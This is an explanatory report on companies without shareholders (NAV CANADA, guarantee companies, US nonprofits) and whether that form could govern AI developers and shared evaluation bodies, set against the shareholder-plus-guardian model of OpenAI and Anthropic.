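# AI developers and shared evaluation bodies without shareholders: ownership, boards and finance

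## What a company without shareholders is

A non-share company has no share capital and so no shareholders. It can own property, borrow, hire staff and sell services like any other company. It usually has members, people or organisations with a legal right to vote on directors and on changes to the constitution, but they have no claim on its profits. The company keeps whatever it earns beyond its costs, and it pays for growth with debt, fees, gifts and reserves.

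Charities, clubs and professional bodies have long used this form. Large infrastructure companies have adopted it more recently, including NAV CANADA, which runs Canada's air traffic control, and Welsh Water, which supplies water in Wales. In AI it is still mostly a proposal. Adrian Tate and Christian Stadler, writing for Warwick Business School in late 2023, suggested that AI developers adopt the British version. The form could also be used for shared evaluation bodies, which set tests or examine AI systems for several developers. Whether it suits either use depends on how much money such a company can raise and who ends up controlling it. Both depend on what, if anything, replaces the functions of shares.

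### What a share does

An ordinary share gives its holder four rights: to vote on who sits on the board, to receive part of any profit the board decides to pay out, to sell the share, and, if the company closes, to receive part of what remains after creditors are paid.

These rights support one another. Someone who will receive a share of the profit has a reason to vote for directors who will produce it. An outsider who thinks the directors are doing badly can buy enough shares to replace them. Economists call the shareholders' financial rights a "residual claim", a claim on what is left once the company has paid everyone it owes under contract.

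Without shares, the right to vote belongs to the members or, where there are no separate members, to the sitting directors, who then choose their own successors (a self-electing board). Nobody has a right to the profit, because a distribution ban lets the company earn a surplus but not pay it to members, directors or others who control it. The right to sell also disappears, since a membership normally has no price. Who gets the leftovers depends on the law and on the company's articles, its founding constitution. The assets may pass to a charity, a similar body or the state, but they may also go back to the members, since the company's form does not by itself prevent this.

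### The Canadian, British and American versions

Canada's version is the easiest to follow because a single federal statute, the *Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act* (Government of Canada, 2009), covers most of it. Section 34 bars the corporation from giving any profit or property to a member, director or officer, directly or indirectly, unless doing so furthers its activities or another part of the Act permits it. Members are not liable for the corporation's debts. Directors may borrow on its credit without asking the members, unless the articles, the by-laws or a unanimous agreement of the members provide otherwise. That default matters in a company that gets most of its outside money from debt, because the members elect the directors but do not vote on the loans.

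Under the Government of Canada's Act, the directors also issue memberships, subject to the articles and any conditions in the by-laws. A membership ends when the member dies, resigns or is no longer eligible under the corporation's rules, when a fixed term runs out, or when the corporation dissolves.

Members elect the directors at a meeting. If the articles allow it, the board may add directors until the next annual meeting, up to a third of the number that members elected at the last one. The board can also fill most casual vacancies, unless the by-laws reserve that choice for the members. Members can remove a director by ordinary resolution, a simple majority vote, at a special meeting. But if a class of members has the exclusive right to elect a director, only that class can remove the director. This exception protects stakeholder seats, which are board seats filled by a named group such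 as customers or staff.

Canadian non-share companies follow one of two rules when they wind up. Under the Government of Canada's Act, registered charities and companies that have received more than a set amount in public donations or government grants must give whatever is left to "qualified donees", a tax-law category made up largely of charities and public bodies. Every other company follows its articles, and if those are silent, the liquidator divides the property equally among the memberships. A company funded only by fees therefore has no automatic asset lock, the rule that keeps assets with the purpose on sale or winding-up. If twenty AI developers founded an evaluation body in Canada, funded it only through fees and left its articles silent on winding-up, each would be entitled to a twentieth of the remaining property.

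The British version is the company limited by guarantee. Its members buy no shares, but each promises to pay a small fixed sum, often one pound, towards the company's debts if it fails. Under the Companies Act 2006, they can remove a director by ordinary resolution, as shareholders can. The Act does not forbid the company to pay profits to its members. A ban on doing so normally comes from the company's articles or its charitable status, as do the rules on where its assets may go.

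*The Role of Non-Share Capital Corporations in Providing Essential Public Services*, an article in the Canadian journal *The Philanthropist* with figures from about 2003, describes how Welsh Water chose its members and directors at the time. The board advertised for members and asked suitable organisations to publicise the search. A selection panel assessed applicants against published criteria such as experience, independence and integrity, and the full board appointed the members. The company had about 50 members, who were unpaid apart from expenses. A committee of directors proposed candidates for the board, the board approved them, and the members elected them at the annual meeting.

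The procedure is circular because directors choose the members who vote on the directors. All nine directors were also members. But the board needed the members' approval for certain major transactions, changes to the constitution and the appointment of the auditors.

Each US state writes its own company law, so the rules and names for corporations without shareholders vary. Delaware's statute calls them "nonstock corporations" and New York's calls them "not-for-profit corporations". The Illinois General Assembly's *Shares and dividends prohibited*, a section of that state's nonprofit law, bars a corporation from issuing shares, paying dividends or handing its assets to members, directors or officers. The corporation may still pay those people reasonable compensation for services and make some distributions when it dissolves. The Maine Legislature's *Shares of stock and dividends prohibited*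 sets similar rules, and also lets a corporation give its members benefits that fit its purposes without counting them as distributions of income. Many states also allow a corporation to have no members, in which case the board elects its own directors. The bans on shares and on payouts are separate rules that usually come together, but Delaware lets a nonstock corporation give its members a share in profits unless its founders set it up as a nonprofit.

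A company's form comes from company law, its tax exemption from tax law, and its charitable status from a further registration with its own conditions. Boise State University's *What is a non-profit corporation?* explains that nonprofit corporations in the United States often, but not always, hold a tax exemption, such as the one under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. *The Philanthropist*'s article notes that British companies limited by guarantee are taxable, unlike their Canadian counterparts. The medical insurer BUPA, a large commercial business, is one of these British companies. When someone calls an AI laboratory "a nonprofit", they may mean its company form or its tax status, which carry different restrictions.

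### Five forms side by side

Arguments about AI companies often refer to three related forms. A cooperative belongs to its customers, workers or suppliers and may pay them part of its surplus, usually in proportion to their trade with it. A public benefit corporation is a US company with shareholders, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took this form and added a trust with power over its board. A foundation-owned company is an otherwise ordinary business in which a foundation holds the controlling shares.

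Foundations own some well-known companies. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, the law professors Hwang and Lund (2025) give the brewer Carlsberg, the Guardian newspaper and Rolex as examples. They also cite an estimate that Denmark has roughly 1,400 such foundations, which account for 5–10% of the country's economic activity and about half of its research and development.

| Form | Who elects the directors | Who may receive profit | Can holders sell a stake? | Who receives what is left at the end |
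|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-share company with members | Members | Nobody, under a distribution ban | No | Charity, similar body, state or members, depending on law and articles |
| Non-share company with a self-electing board | Sitting directors | Nobody, under a distribution ban | No | Usually a charity or similar body, depending on law and articles |
| Cooperative | Members, usually one vote each | Members, often by volume of trade | Rarely; the cooperative usually buys the member out | Members or another cooperative, depending on law and rules |
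| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders | Yes | Shareholders |
| Foundation-owned company | The foundation, through its voting shares | The foundation and any other shareholders | Yes, though the foundation normally keeps control | The foundation and any other shareholders |

A foundation-owned company can sell shares to outsiders while the foundation keeps most of the votes. A non-share company has nothing comparable to sell, and most of the argument about whether it can pay for AI development starts from this fact. Despite its name, a public benefit corporation is much like an ordinary company. Its shareholders keep all four rights, and it differs in what its directors have to consider.

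### Where a surplus of 100 goes

Suppose two firms that test AI models each finish the year with 100 left over, ignoring tax. One has shareholders, and its board pays out 40 as a dividend and keeps 60 for new computers. The shareholders now have 40 in cash, and their shares are worth roughly 60 more than before. They can turn that 60 into cash by selling their shares, so all of the 100 either has reached them or could.

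The other firm is a non-share company. Its board can put the 100 into reserves, repay a loan, buy the same computers or charge its clients less next year. It may not pay out profit, so its members receive no dividend, and they hold nothing that could rise in price. New York's version of this rule, the New York State Senate's *Income from corporate activities*, expressly allows a corporation to charge fees and make an "incidental profit" if the profit goes back into maintaining, expanding or running its lawful activities. A non-share company that could not make a surplus would have trouble borrowing.

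The people in charge can still receive some of the 100 through higher pay. If the board had raised executive pay by 30 during the year, the surplus would have been 70, and the law would not have treated the 30 as a distribution. The statutes limit this only loosely. Illinois and Maine require pay to be reasonable, which in practice tends to mean comparable with pay for similar jobs elsewhere, and similar jobs in AI pay very well. New York law, as published by the New York State Senate, generally bars people from joining the board's deliberation or vote on their own pay, except for fees that go to all directors alike.

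Members can also receive value from the firm through lower prices. Suppose ten developers are the firm's only members and its only clients. If the board cuts next year's fees by 100, the ten together save 100, much as if they had received a dividend. This is not improper, since many non-share companies exist to provide low-priced services to their members, and Maine's allowance for member benefits leaves room for it. But if members value the firm for its low fees, it is under some pressure to run fewer tests. If the firm instead kept the 100 and then closed, each of the ten would receive 10 under the Canadian default, which applies when a company's articles don't specify who gets the remaining assets.

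### Why a ban on payouts might earn trust

Henry Hansmann's 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* gives the classic reason to trust a company more for having a distribution ban, despite these leaks. When buyers cannot easily judge a service, a seller with owners can deliver a little less than it promised and keep the difference. Buyers suspect this but cannot write a contract that rules it out, because nobody can check the result well enough to enforce it. Hansmann called this contract failure. It gives buyers reason to prefer a seller whose controllers cannot keep the difference. His examples, as Hwang and Lund recount them, included nursing homes, colleges and hospitals, where patients arriving in an emergency cannot shop around.

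An AI safety evaluation looks like a strong case of the same problem. The evaluator gives a model a set of tasks and reports whether, for example, it helped with a cyberattack or deceived the people overseeing it. If the evaluator reports no dangerous capability, the model may have none, or the testers may have written weak prompts, stopped after two days when the job needed two months, or tested an earlier version than the one the developer released. A reader of the report might be unable to tell these cases apart. A regulator or business customer usually cannot repeat the work, since the developer controls access to the model and the evaluator may keep its questions secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers. They also learn slowly from experience. An accident that a better test would have prevented may come years later or not at all, so a clean record may be due to luck.

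Hansmann's theory fits AI evaluation poorly in one respect, because he assumes that the buyer wants quality. A developer that pays for an evaluation may be content with a lenient one, while the people who need it to be rigorous often pay nothing. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (Ellman, 1982) makes a related criticism, that Hansmann's model is seriously flawed because it does not separate donors from customers. In Ellman's view, contract failure helps to explain nonprofits that serve donors but only confuses the analysis of those that serve their own customers, which he called mutual benefit nonprofits. An evaluation body that developers effectively own and pay is much closer to a mutual benefit nonprofit than to a charity, so the public would need its own reasons to trust it, even though its members may already have excellent ones.

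Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned Hansmann's idea into a formal model, in which an entrepreneur gives up the right to take profit in order to reassure customers, staff and donors. The person in charge can still benefit from a surplus in this model, but only through perquisites such as better offices or an easier workload, which are worth less to them than cash. Suppose, for illustration, that skipping a week of testing saves 10. An owner keeps the 10, while the manager of a non-share company can only turn it into perquisites worth 5. If each would give up 6 to avoid a bad conscience and the risk of exposure, only the owner gains by skipping the week.

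The result depends heavily on exposure costing both managers the same 6. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (*American Business Law Journal*, 2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy and that comparing the two managers' gains from cheating is a mistake of method. The comparison can mislead because a manager who owns no shares loses nothing when a scandal lowers the share price. If exposure costs that manager only 4, the comforts worth 5 are reason enough to cut the week of testing.

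Hwang and Lund raise a different objection, that contract failure explains too few of the cases. Nonprofits and foundations also run businesses that make beer, sweets and furniture, which buyers can judge well for themselves. Hwang and Lund suggest that purpose keeps these businesses going, and that it can partly replace shareholders by giving managers a direction and staff a motive. The idea is attractive for AI companies, many of which recruit on their mission, but the support for it is fairly weak. Hwang and Lund themselves call the evidence on comparative success anecdotal, and several of their best-known examples are foundation-owned companies, which have shares and can sell some of them.

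### Boards with no owner behind them

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) argues that nonprofits dominate the activities that donors finance because nobody holds a residual claim on a nonprofit, so donors don't have to worry that their gifts will be paid out as dividends. In a company with shareholders, a contract is unlikely to remove that worry.

It solves only half of the donor's problem, though, because managers can still misuse the money. As a last resort, an outsider can take over a company with traded shares and dismiss its managers, but nobody can buy control of a nonprofit. Fama and Jensen therefore expected a nonprofit's managers to propose and carry out decisions, and a separate board to approve and monitor them. They expected the board to have few or no voting insiders and often to choose its own successors. Most members would be substantial donors who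 served without pay. They would in effect keep their seats by continuing to give money or time, which would show other donors that they took the job seriously.

On this account, a board can be trusted to elect its own members when they are large donors. An AI evaluator or developer that lives on fees may have no such donors. If its managers pick a board of outside experts and that board then chooses its own successors, the arrangement is close to the one that Fama and Jensen thought would give little assurance against collusion. Giving the company's members the power to dismiss directors could substitute for the missing takeover threat, so the rules on who becomes a member deserve at least as much attention as the rules on who becomes a director.

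Members may not bother to vote. Fama and Jensen cite two American savings and loan associations whose annual meetings drew four depositors in total over more than a decade. They did not regard this as a disaster, because depositors had more power over managers by withdrawing their money than by voting. A developer that belongs to a shared evaluation body and pays for its work has a similar power, because it can leave and stop paying. But a developer might leave because the tests were too good, whereas depositors usually leave because of bad management.

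That possibility is a form of commercial drift, the gradual or sudden shift of an organisation from its founding purpose towards revenue, growth or the interests of those who pay it. A ban on distributing profit removes one cause of drift, owners who want dividends. It does much less to restrain managers who want to run a larger organisation, or clients who want an easier test. For example, an evaluator that quietly drops its slowest and least welcome test after two clients complain has drifted, even if it has never distributed any profit.

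## The case for AI developers governed by members

The main argument for running AI developers without shareholders is that nobody could buy control of them. The founders decide in the constitution who will hold votes, and can include the people who use the service, the people who work there and the government. Supporters can also point to Canada, where a company built this way has for thirty years run a technically demanding service that lives depend on.

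### Why Canada chose a company without shares

Until 1996 Canada's transport department ran the country's air navigation system, which included control towers, radar, the centres that guide aircraft between airports, and weather and flight information for pilots. A tax on air passengers covered most of the cost but rarely all of it. Because the system was part of a government department, its budget was cut along with those of other government services, and government purchasing rules made buying equipment slow and expensive. Installing one radar took the department six years and cost about C$18 million. NAV CANADA later did similar jobs in six months for about C$6 million.

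The airlines expected to pay the whole cost eventually, through higher ticket taxes if nothing changed, so they wanted some control over the spending. They opposed the government's first plan, which was a wholly state-owned company. Airlines, pilots and controllers agreed on a non-share company instead. On 1 November 1996, it bought the system from the government for C$1.5 billion, all of it borrowed.

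They had also considered an ordinary company. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, John Crichton, who ran NAV CANADA for many years, told members of Parliament why they rejected it. Air traffic control is a natural monopoly, a service that only one supplier can sensibly provide, because rival controllers could give the same pilot opposite instructions. A company owned by shareholders would have had customers with nowhere else to go. The airlines preferred a company whose profits would ultimately come back to them, and Crichton thought that customers on the board could press a monopoly to perform as if it had competitors.

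The other parties had their own reasons to agree. The unions were reassured that the company had no investors and that they had seats on its board. The government avoided appearing to sell out a public service to private interests, and found it easier to grant a monopoly to a company that nobody owned. Groups with opposed interests could all accept this form of company, which counts in its favour for AI, where few people would want the customers, the staff or the state to be in sole charge.

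### Who fills the fifteen seats

NAV CANADA has five members, according to its *Board of Directors*: the federal government, the commercial air carriers, general aviation (private and business flying), the unions, and a "Director member" that acts for the board. Some accounts count four because they leave out the Director member. Transport Canada, now the safety regulator, names the bodies through which most of these groups vote.

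| Group | Who chooses its directors | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial air carriers | National Airlines Council of Canada | 4 |
| Government | Government of Canada | 3 |
| Staff | Employee unions | 2 |
| General aviation | Canadian Business Aviation Association | 1 |
| Independents | The Director member, for the board as a whole | 4 |
| Chief executive | The board, which hires the chief executive | 1 |

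A majority of the full board is eight. The carriers and the government together have seven seats, so they cannot carry a vote alone, even though the carriers pay most of the bills and the government can change the law. The carriers and the independents are the only two groups that can reach eight together, which gives the independents a good deal of weight. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2005), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, the ten directors from the four outside groups choose the independents for their expertise. That part of the board is therefore close to self-electing, though the directors who choose it answer to several constituencies.

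The margin is also thin, because seven votes are enough if decisions need only a majority of the directors present and two directors from other groups miss a meeting. However, Canadian law requires directors to act in the company's interests rather than those of whoever elected them, so the four groups need not vote as blocs.

The rules on who may sit on the board limit the groups' influence as much as the seat count does. The by-laws bar members of Parliament and of provincial and territorial legislatures, as well as employees of all three levels of government. They also bar directors and employees of any organisation with a material interest as a supplier, client or customer of the air navigation system. An airline can therefore help to choose four directors but cannot choose its own executives. The groups can still pick people who used to work in the industry. In fiscal 2023 the board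 included a former senior vice president of Air Canada, a former finance vice president of the airline WestJet and a former president of the controllers' union. They knew the business but did not work for any of its customers, though a former executive may still see things much as an airline does.

Most NAV CANADA directors who served the whole of fiscal 2023 earned between C$105,000 and C$127,500 in fees, and the chair earned about C$192,000. Directors serve terms of up to three years and, apart from the chief executive, no more than twelve years in total. Fama and Jensen expected unpaid donors to keep a nonprofit's managers honest. NAV CANADA instead relies on organised groups with money or jobs at stake, which can decline to re-elect a director they think has done badly.

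Executives receive a salary plus annual and long-term bonuses, all in cash. The chief executive's base salary in fiscal 2023 was C$625,000, and the company aims to pay around the middle of the market. An AI developer could write similar contracts. But many researchers at its rivals hold shares that may multiply in value, so it would have to match those shares with cash or persuade people to work for less.

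### McCallum's explanation of its success

*The Role of Non-Share Capital Corporations in Providing Essential Public Services* lists six reasons why NAV CANADA had done well, according to Duncan McCallum, who studied what he called consumer service corporations. Customers appoint enough directors to keep managers looking for savings and better service. The company has a narrow and simple purpose, to control air traffic in Canadian airspace and in the international airspace delegated to Canada. It runs its operations directly and has a strong management team. The board's rules limit conflicts of interest (McCallum's version also excludes union officials).

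His remaining reasons concern the state. Parliament trusted the users to protect their own interests, so no regulator sets the company's prices directly. But the government can veto material changes to the corporate structure and direct the company on safety, service to remote regions and Canada's international obligations. If NAV CANADA closes, its remaining assets go back to the government, which makes this one of the stronger asset locks among non-share companies.

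McCallum was explaining one success after the fact, without a failed company to compare it with. A monopoly whose customers must pay would probably have done reasonably well under several constitutions. His list is still useful for AI because it separates what a developer could write into its own articles from what it could not. A developer could immediately bar suppliers and large customers from its board, but it could give a government a veto over its structure that a later board could not remove only if the government agreed to take part or Parliament passed a law.

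NAV CANADA's narrow purpose would be hard for an AI developer to copy. NAV CANADA's directors can judge their managers by delays, charges and the number of times aircraft came too close together. A laboratory that promises to develop AI for everyone's benefit gives its directors no comparable measures, and it could say that almost any product serves that promise. A developer that built models only for medical research, for example, would fit McCallum's theory better than one that sold a general assistant.

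### The operating record

GAO studied NAV CANADA and the air navigation companies of Australia, Germany, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In Canada, incidents in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow fell from an average of 0.96 per 100,000 movements in 1999/2000 to 0.79 in 2003/04. Transport Canada confirmed an overall decline in aviation incidents. NAV CANADA had meanwhile saved money by cutting 1,100 mostly administrative jobs, 17% of its workforce, without any visible harm to safety. By August 2016, the company reported a rate of 0.52 for the same kind of incident.

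This is good evidence that a non-share company can run a dangerous service well, but much weaker evidence that it does so better than other companies. Safety held steady or improved at all five providers. Three of them belonged wholly to their governments, and the British one was owned by the government, airlines, staff and an airport company. At Germany's state-owned provider, incidents of aircraft passing too close fell from 23 in 1995 to 8 in 2003. All five had begun to operate as businesses, with their own revenue and a separate safety regulator, and that change may account for most of the improvement. GAO also relied heavily on the providers' own figures and warned that comparisons with the years before the change were generally not feasible.

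A larger comparison gives some support to putting users on the board. In *Motivating air navigation service provider performance*, Adler, Delhaye and colleagues (2020) estimated the efficiency of 37 European providers over nine years. Providers with mixed public and private ownership and stakeholder involvement were significantly more efficient at guiding aircraft between airports than state agencies or government corporations. The sample did not include NAV CANADA, and the result does not show that removing shares helps. The study's theory also predicts good performance from private companies whose stakeholders are their shareholders, which suggests that users' voice may matter more than the absence of shares.

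By about 2003, the airlines were paying 28% less than the old passenger tax had collected, according to *The Role of Non-Share Capital Corporations in Providing Essential Public Services*. The charging principles in the company's statute do not allow it to set charges for profit, and users can appeal to a public agency if they think it has broken them. Some of the saving may have come at the expense of smaller users, since GAO found that the five providers had introduced or raised fees for general aviation. In Canada, though, most private aircraft owners were paying less than C$100 a year in 2017, well below the cost of serving them.

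More recently NAV CANADA (2026) raised its charges by an average of 1.92% from 1 September, partly to rebuild a reserve that the pandemic had emptied. It gave users sixty days to comment, then went ahead with its proposal. Having customers as members evidently does not let them set their own charges.

Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on or near a runway without permission, have become more common in Canada. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Risk of collision from runway incursions* reports 639 in 2024, up from 539 in 2018 and the most in fifteen years of data. The rate per 100,000 runway movements roughly doubled between 2010 and 2024, so heavier traffic does not fully explain the increase. However, Global News' *Aircraft runway incursions rise in Canada, but one key metric levels off* reports an average of about one high-risk incursion a year since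 2018, fewer than in the decade before, and no recent collision has resulted from one.

NAV CANADA can fairly be blamed for only part of the increase. Pilots, vehicle drivers and airport layouts all contribute, and airports with flight schools have some of the highest rates. But the safety board's chairman, Yoan Marier, told Global News that a shortage of air traffic controllers was part of the cause, and NAV CANADA is responsible for controllers.

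The shortage was already evident in 2025. Over the Canada Day weekend at Vancouver airport, more than 200 flights left late and airlines cancelled 23. In late August another 195 were late and 100 never left, which the airport attributed to "staffing constraints" at NAV CANADA. CityNews' *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the company had more than 2,100 controllers but was still about 170, or roughly 7%, short of its target. GAO put the number of controllers at about 2,300 in 2005, so if the two counts are comparable, the company now has somewhat fewer.

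Delays have fallen sharply since. NAV CANADA (2026) reported in July that, by its own figures, traffic restrictions due at least partly to its staffing or equipment affected 0.15% of scheduled flights at the four busiest airports between 1 May and 7 July, compared with 1.72% a year earlier. The company achieved this partly by bringing back more than 50 retired controllers, paying extra for busy shifts and stopping staff from taking accumulated time off at peak periods. In Global News' *NAV Canada ‘scraping the barrel’ to prevent flight disruptions, says expert*, John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, said the company was "scraping the barrel" and risked souring relations with the controllers' union. But the union supported the extra pay, and about 80% of its members approved it.

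The pandemic, an ageing workforce and long training times probably explain more of Nav Canada's controller shortage than its company form does. The United States and Europe have proportionally larger shortages, according to CityNews' *Nav Canada faces air controller shortage as travel season dawns* (2026), and the federal government owns the US system. It is still plausible that the board contributed. Controllers take up to two and a half years to train, so a larger intake raises the airlines' charges now and shortens their delays only later, and directors elected by the airlines could be slow to approve it. Similarly, customers on an AI developer's board might prefer cheaper models this year to safety research that produces results in three years.

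### Tate and Stadler's proposal for AI

Tate and Stadler wrote their Warwick Business School article the week after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. They argued that the usual company forms could not keep commercial interests from controlling AI. A large shareholder pushes an ordinary company to seek returns, and a hostile buyer might take it over. OpenAI had tried to avoid this by putting a nonprofit board above a business that could pay investors only a limited profit. Tate and Stadler blamed Microsoft, which they said held 49% of that business, for getting the board's decision reversed. They also doubted that certification as a "B Corp", a label for companies that meet certain social standards, would protect an AI developer well enough.

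They proposed using a company limited by guarantee. Because such a company has no shares to buy, they argued, an outsider can manipulate it only through its members, whose powers are more limited and more diluted than those of shareholders. To reduce the remaining risk, they suggested admitting only people with some experience or knowledge of governance, or with a record of community or non-profit work.

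Tate and Stadler gave two examples of companies that already work this way: the medical insurer Bupa and the technology firm n2 Group. n2 Group owns the NAG Library, a collection of software for numerical calculation that customers in finance, aerospace and nuclear fusion have relied on for decades. Tate and Stadler attribute part of that trust to the company's independence from shareholders. Tate is chief executive of NAG, the business behind the library. His inside knowledge of the form is useful, but he is also recommending his own company's structure and using his own product as evidence.

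The NAG Library is also easy to trust because engineers can test its numerical routines on problems with known answers. Nobody can yet check in the same way whether a general AI model will behave well across all the uses people find for it. Independence from shareholders would matter more for such a model, since buyers have less evidence to judge it by, but the library's reputation cannot show that independence would be enough.

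The claim that outsiders can manipulate the company only through its members is too strong. A lender can attach conditions to a loan. A cloud provider can threaten to withhold the computers that run the company's models, and a customer that brings in a third of the revenue can threaten to leave. Microsoft's influence at OpenAI came partly from supplying money and computing power, and a developer without shareholders would need both. Under the British form, Microsoft could not have bought a vote, but OpenAI could still have found its demands very hard to refuse.

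The safeguard on membership tests whether members are competent and public-spirited but does not specify who tests them. If the directors admit the members who will later vote on them, the process is as circular as Welsh Water's. NAV CANADA avoids most of this problem because its outside members are organised groups with seats written into the constitution, and the board cannot replace the airlines with friendlier ones. Tate and Stadler's proposal would be considerably stronger if it included that feature.

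### Developers that tried it, and developers that live on gifts

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years trying to leave ordinary corporate ownership, Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021. The founders believed that a single corporation should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build, and they discussed becoming a company limited by guarantee, among other forms. Google's parent company, Alphabet, would have kept funding the research in return for an exclusive licence to the technology. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in spring 2021.

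The attempt shows that people at a leading laboratory took the form seriously well before Tate and Stadler recommended it, and that a subsidiary has little power to convert itself. Alphabet owned all of DeepMind, so any conversion needed its consent, and DeepMind had lost more than £400 million in 2019 alone. The founders were in effect asking a shareholder to give up control and keep paying. Converting today's large developers would raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because their investors would have to agree, receive compensation or lose their rights by law. A new developer could adopt the form when it is founded, before it has any shares to buy back, but it would then have to raise money without offering shares.

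Some developers have started that way, mostly on gifts and grants. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014. It publishes its models openly, and in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to an open-model project that Ai2 leads. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build open language models, and became a non-profit institute in 2023. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors to work on safer AI.

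These organisations show that research on AI models does not require shareholders, but they provide much less evidence about government by members. Founders and donors created them, and none began with an electorate of customers, staff and government like NAV CANADA's. They are closer to Fama and Jensen's donor-financed nonprofit. They also have far fewer resources than the largest commercial developers.

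### An AI board on the same pattern

The board below is only an illustration. It copies NAV CANADA's board seats and replaces each group with its nearest equivalent at a company that sells access to a general AI model.

| NAV CANADA | Illustrative AI developer | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial air carriers | Businesses that pay for the model | 4 |
| Federal government | Government of the developer's home country | 3 |
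| Unions | Staff | 2 |
| General aviation | Individual subscribers | 1 |
| Independents | Independents chosen by the board | 4 |
| Chief executive | Chief executive | 1 |

Suppose the developer has finished a new model and its safety team asks for six more months of testing. The directors representing business customers and subscribers want to release it now, as does the chief executive, who is worried about a rival's launch. Together they have six votes. The government's directors and the independents have seven and favour waiting. The two staff directors therefore decide the outcome. If they side with the customers, the model is released by eight votes to seven, and if they don't, it waits by nine votes to six. In a company without shares, they would have no stock that might jump in value at launch. This case shows member governance at its best, because the people who know most about the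 model would have the deciding votes and little direct financial reason to hurry. They might still hurry for bonuses, for prestige or because they believed in the model.

The analogy is weaker for the customers' seats on the board. Canada's airlines are few, well organised and easy to identify, and they cannot switch to another air traffic controller. They also have a strong interest in safety, because a failure could destroy their aircraft and kill their passengers. A business that buys access to an AI model can often switch suppliers within weeks, so it has less reason to spend time electing directors. It may also be the developer's competitor or cloud provider. And if the model helps someone attack a third party, the customer may lose nothing.

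It is unclear who the users of an AI model are. A bank might pay a developer for a model and build a customer-service assistant on it that two million people use, many of whom could not name the model. Other people use a free version funded by advertising or investors. One vote per customer would let a developer fill the membership with small accounts, while votes in proportion to spending would give control of the company to a few large firms. *The Role of Non-Share Capital Corporations in Providing Essential Public Services* suggests that NAV CANADA could do without a price regulator because its customers were a small and sophisticated group, whereas a company that serves the general public, such as Welsh Water, may still need one. Most AI developers also serve the general public.

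NAV CANADA's ban on directors from suppliers and customers would also exclude more people in AI. Nearly every large company and university now buys AI services, and many people with technical knowledge work for a developer, a chipmaker or a cloud provider. A strict ban would leave few candidates, many of them retired executives. A looser ban that covered only organisations above a certain share of the developer's sales or purchases would be workable, but someone would have to set the threshold and check it.

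The hardest people to represent on the board are those who never bought the system but may be harmed by it, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help, or a job applicant whom an employer's software wrongly rejects. The government's three directors could speak for some of them, though hardly for a hospital in another country. The developer could turn the four independent seats into public-interest seats, which together with the government's three would make seven, again one short of a majority. But whoever decided which charities or citizens' groups could fill those four seats would hold much of the power the seats were meant to spread.

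Neither passengers nor people who live under flight paths have a seat of their own on NAV CANADA's board. They depend on the airlines' fear of a crash and on the government, which regulates safety from outside. According to GAO, the company must carry out a risk assessment to show that a change in its operations meets the required level of safety, and the Minister of Transport can order it to maintain or increase its services if safety requires it. If an AI developer copied the fifteen-seat board but no government had similar powers over it, its board would have to protect outsiders in a way that Canada has never asked of NAV CANADA's board.

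## The case for keeping shareholders and adding a mission guardian

OpenAI and Anthropic both have shareholders, and both give power over who sits on the board to a mission guardian, a separate foundation or trust whose job is to protect the company's purpose. Defenders of this arrangement often share Tate and Stadler's fear of shareholder control. But they think a developer without shares could never pay for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and would have little influence over how other companies build them.

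### Why the developers want shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later restructured to take in investors. In a December 2024 post, *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission*, it said that it needed more capital than it had expected and that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares with fewer unusual terms.

Investors' preference for shares makes sense because a developer pays for chips and staff long before it knows whether a model will sell. If a new model costs $10 billion and has an even chance of bringing in $30 billion or nothing, a lender would lose the whole loan half the time and would have to charge 100% interest to break even. A shareholder who paid the full cost would get back $15 billion on average, but a company without shares can offer investors only the loan.

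Anthropic also argued, in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models to study them, and somebody has to pay for that. Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026, together with a private placement, raised $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is roughly 3,600 times what LawZero started with. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that day that the money "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported.

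The money also gives the company a reason to hurry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the registration statement that Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public. By his account, Anthropic's core plan is for its AI to improve its own successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concluded that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access, but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Three weeks later, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe. If a rival is about to overtake it, Anthropic may be unable to both follow the plan in its filing and keep Amodei's promise. A guardian is supposed to hold the company to that promise.

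### What a public benefit corporation may do

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

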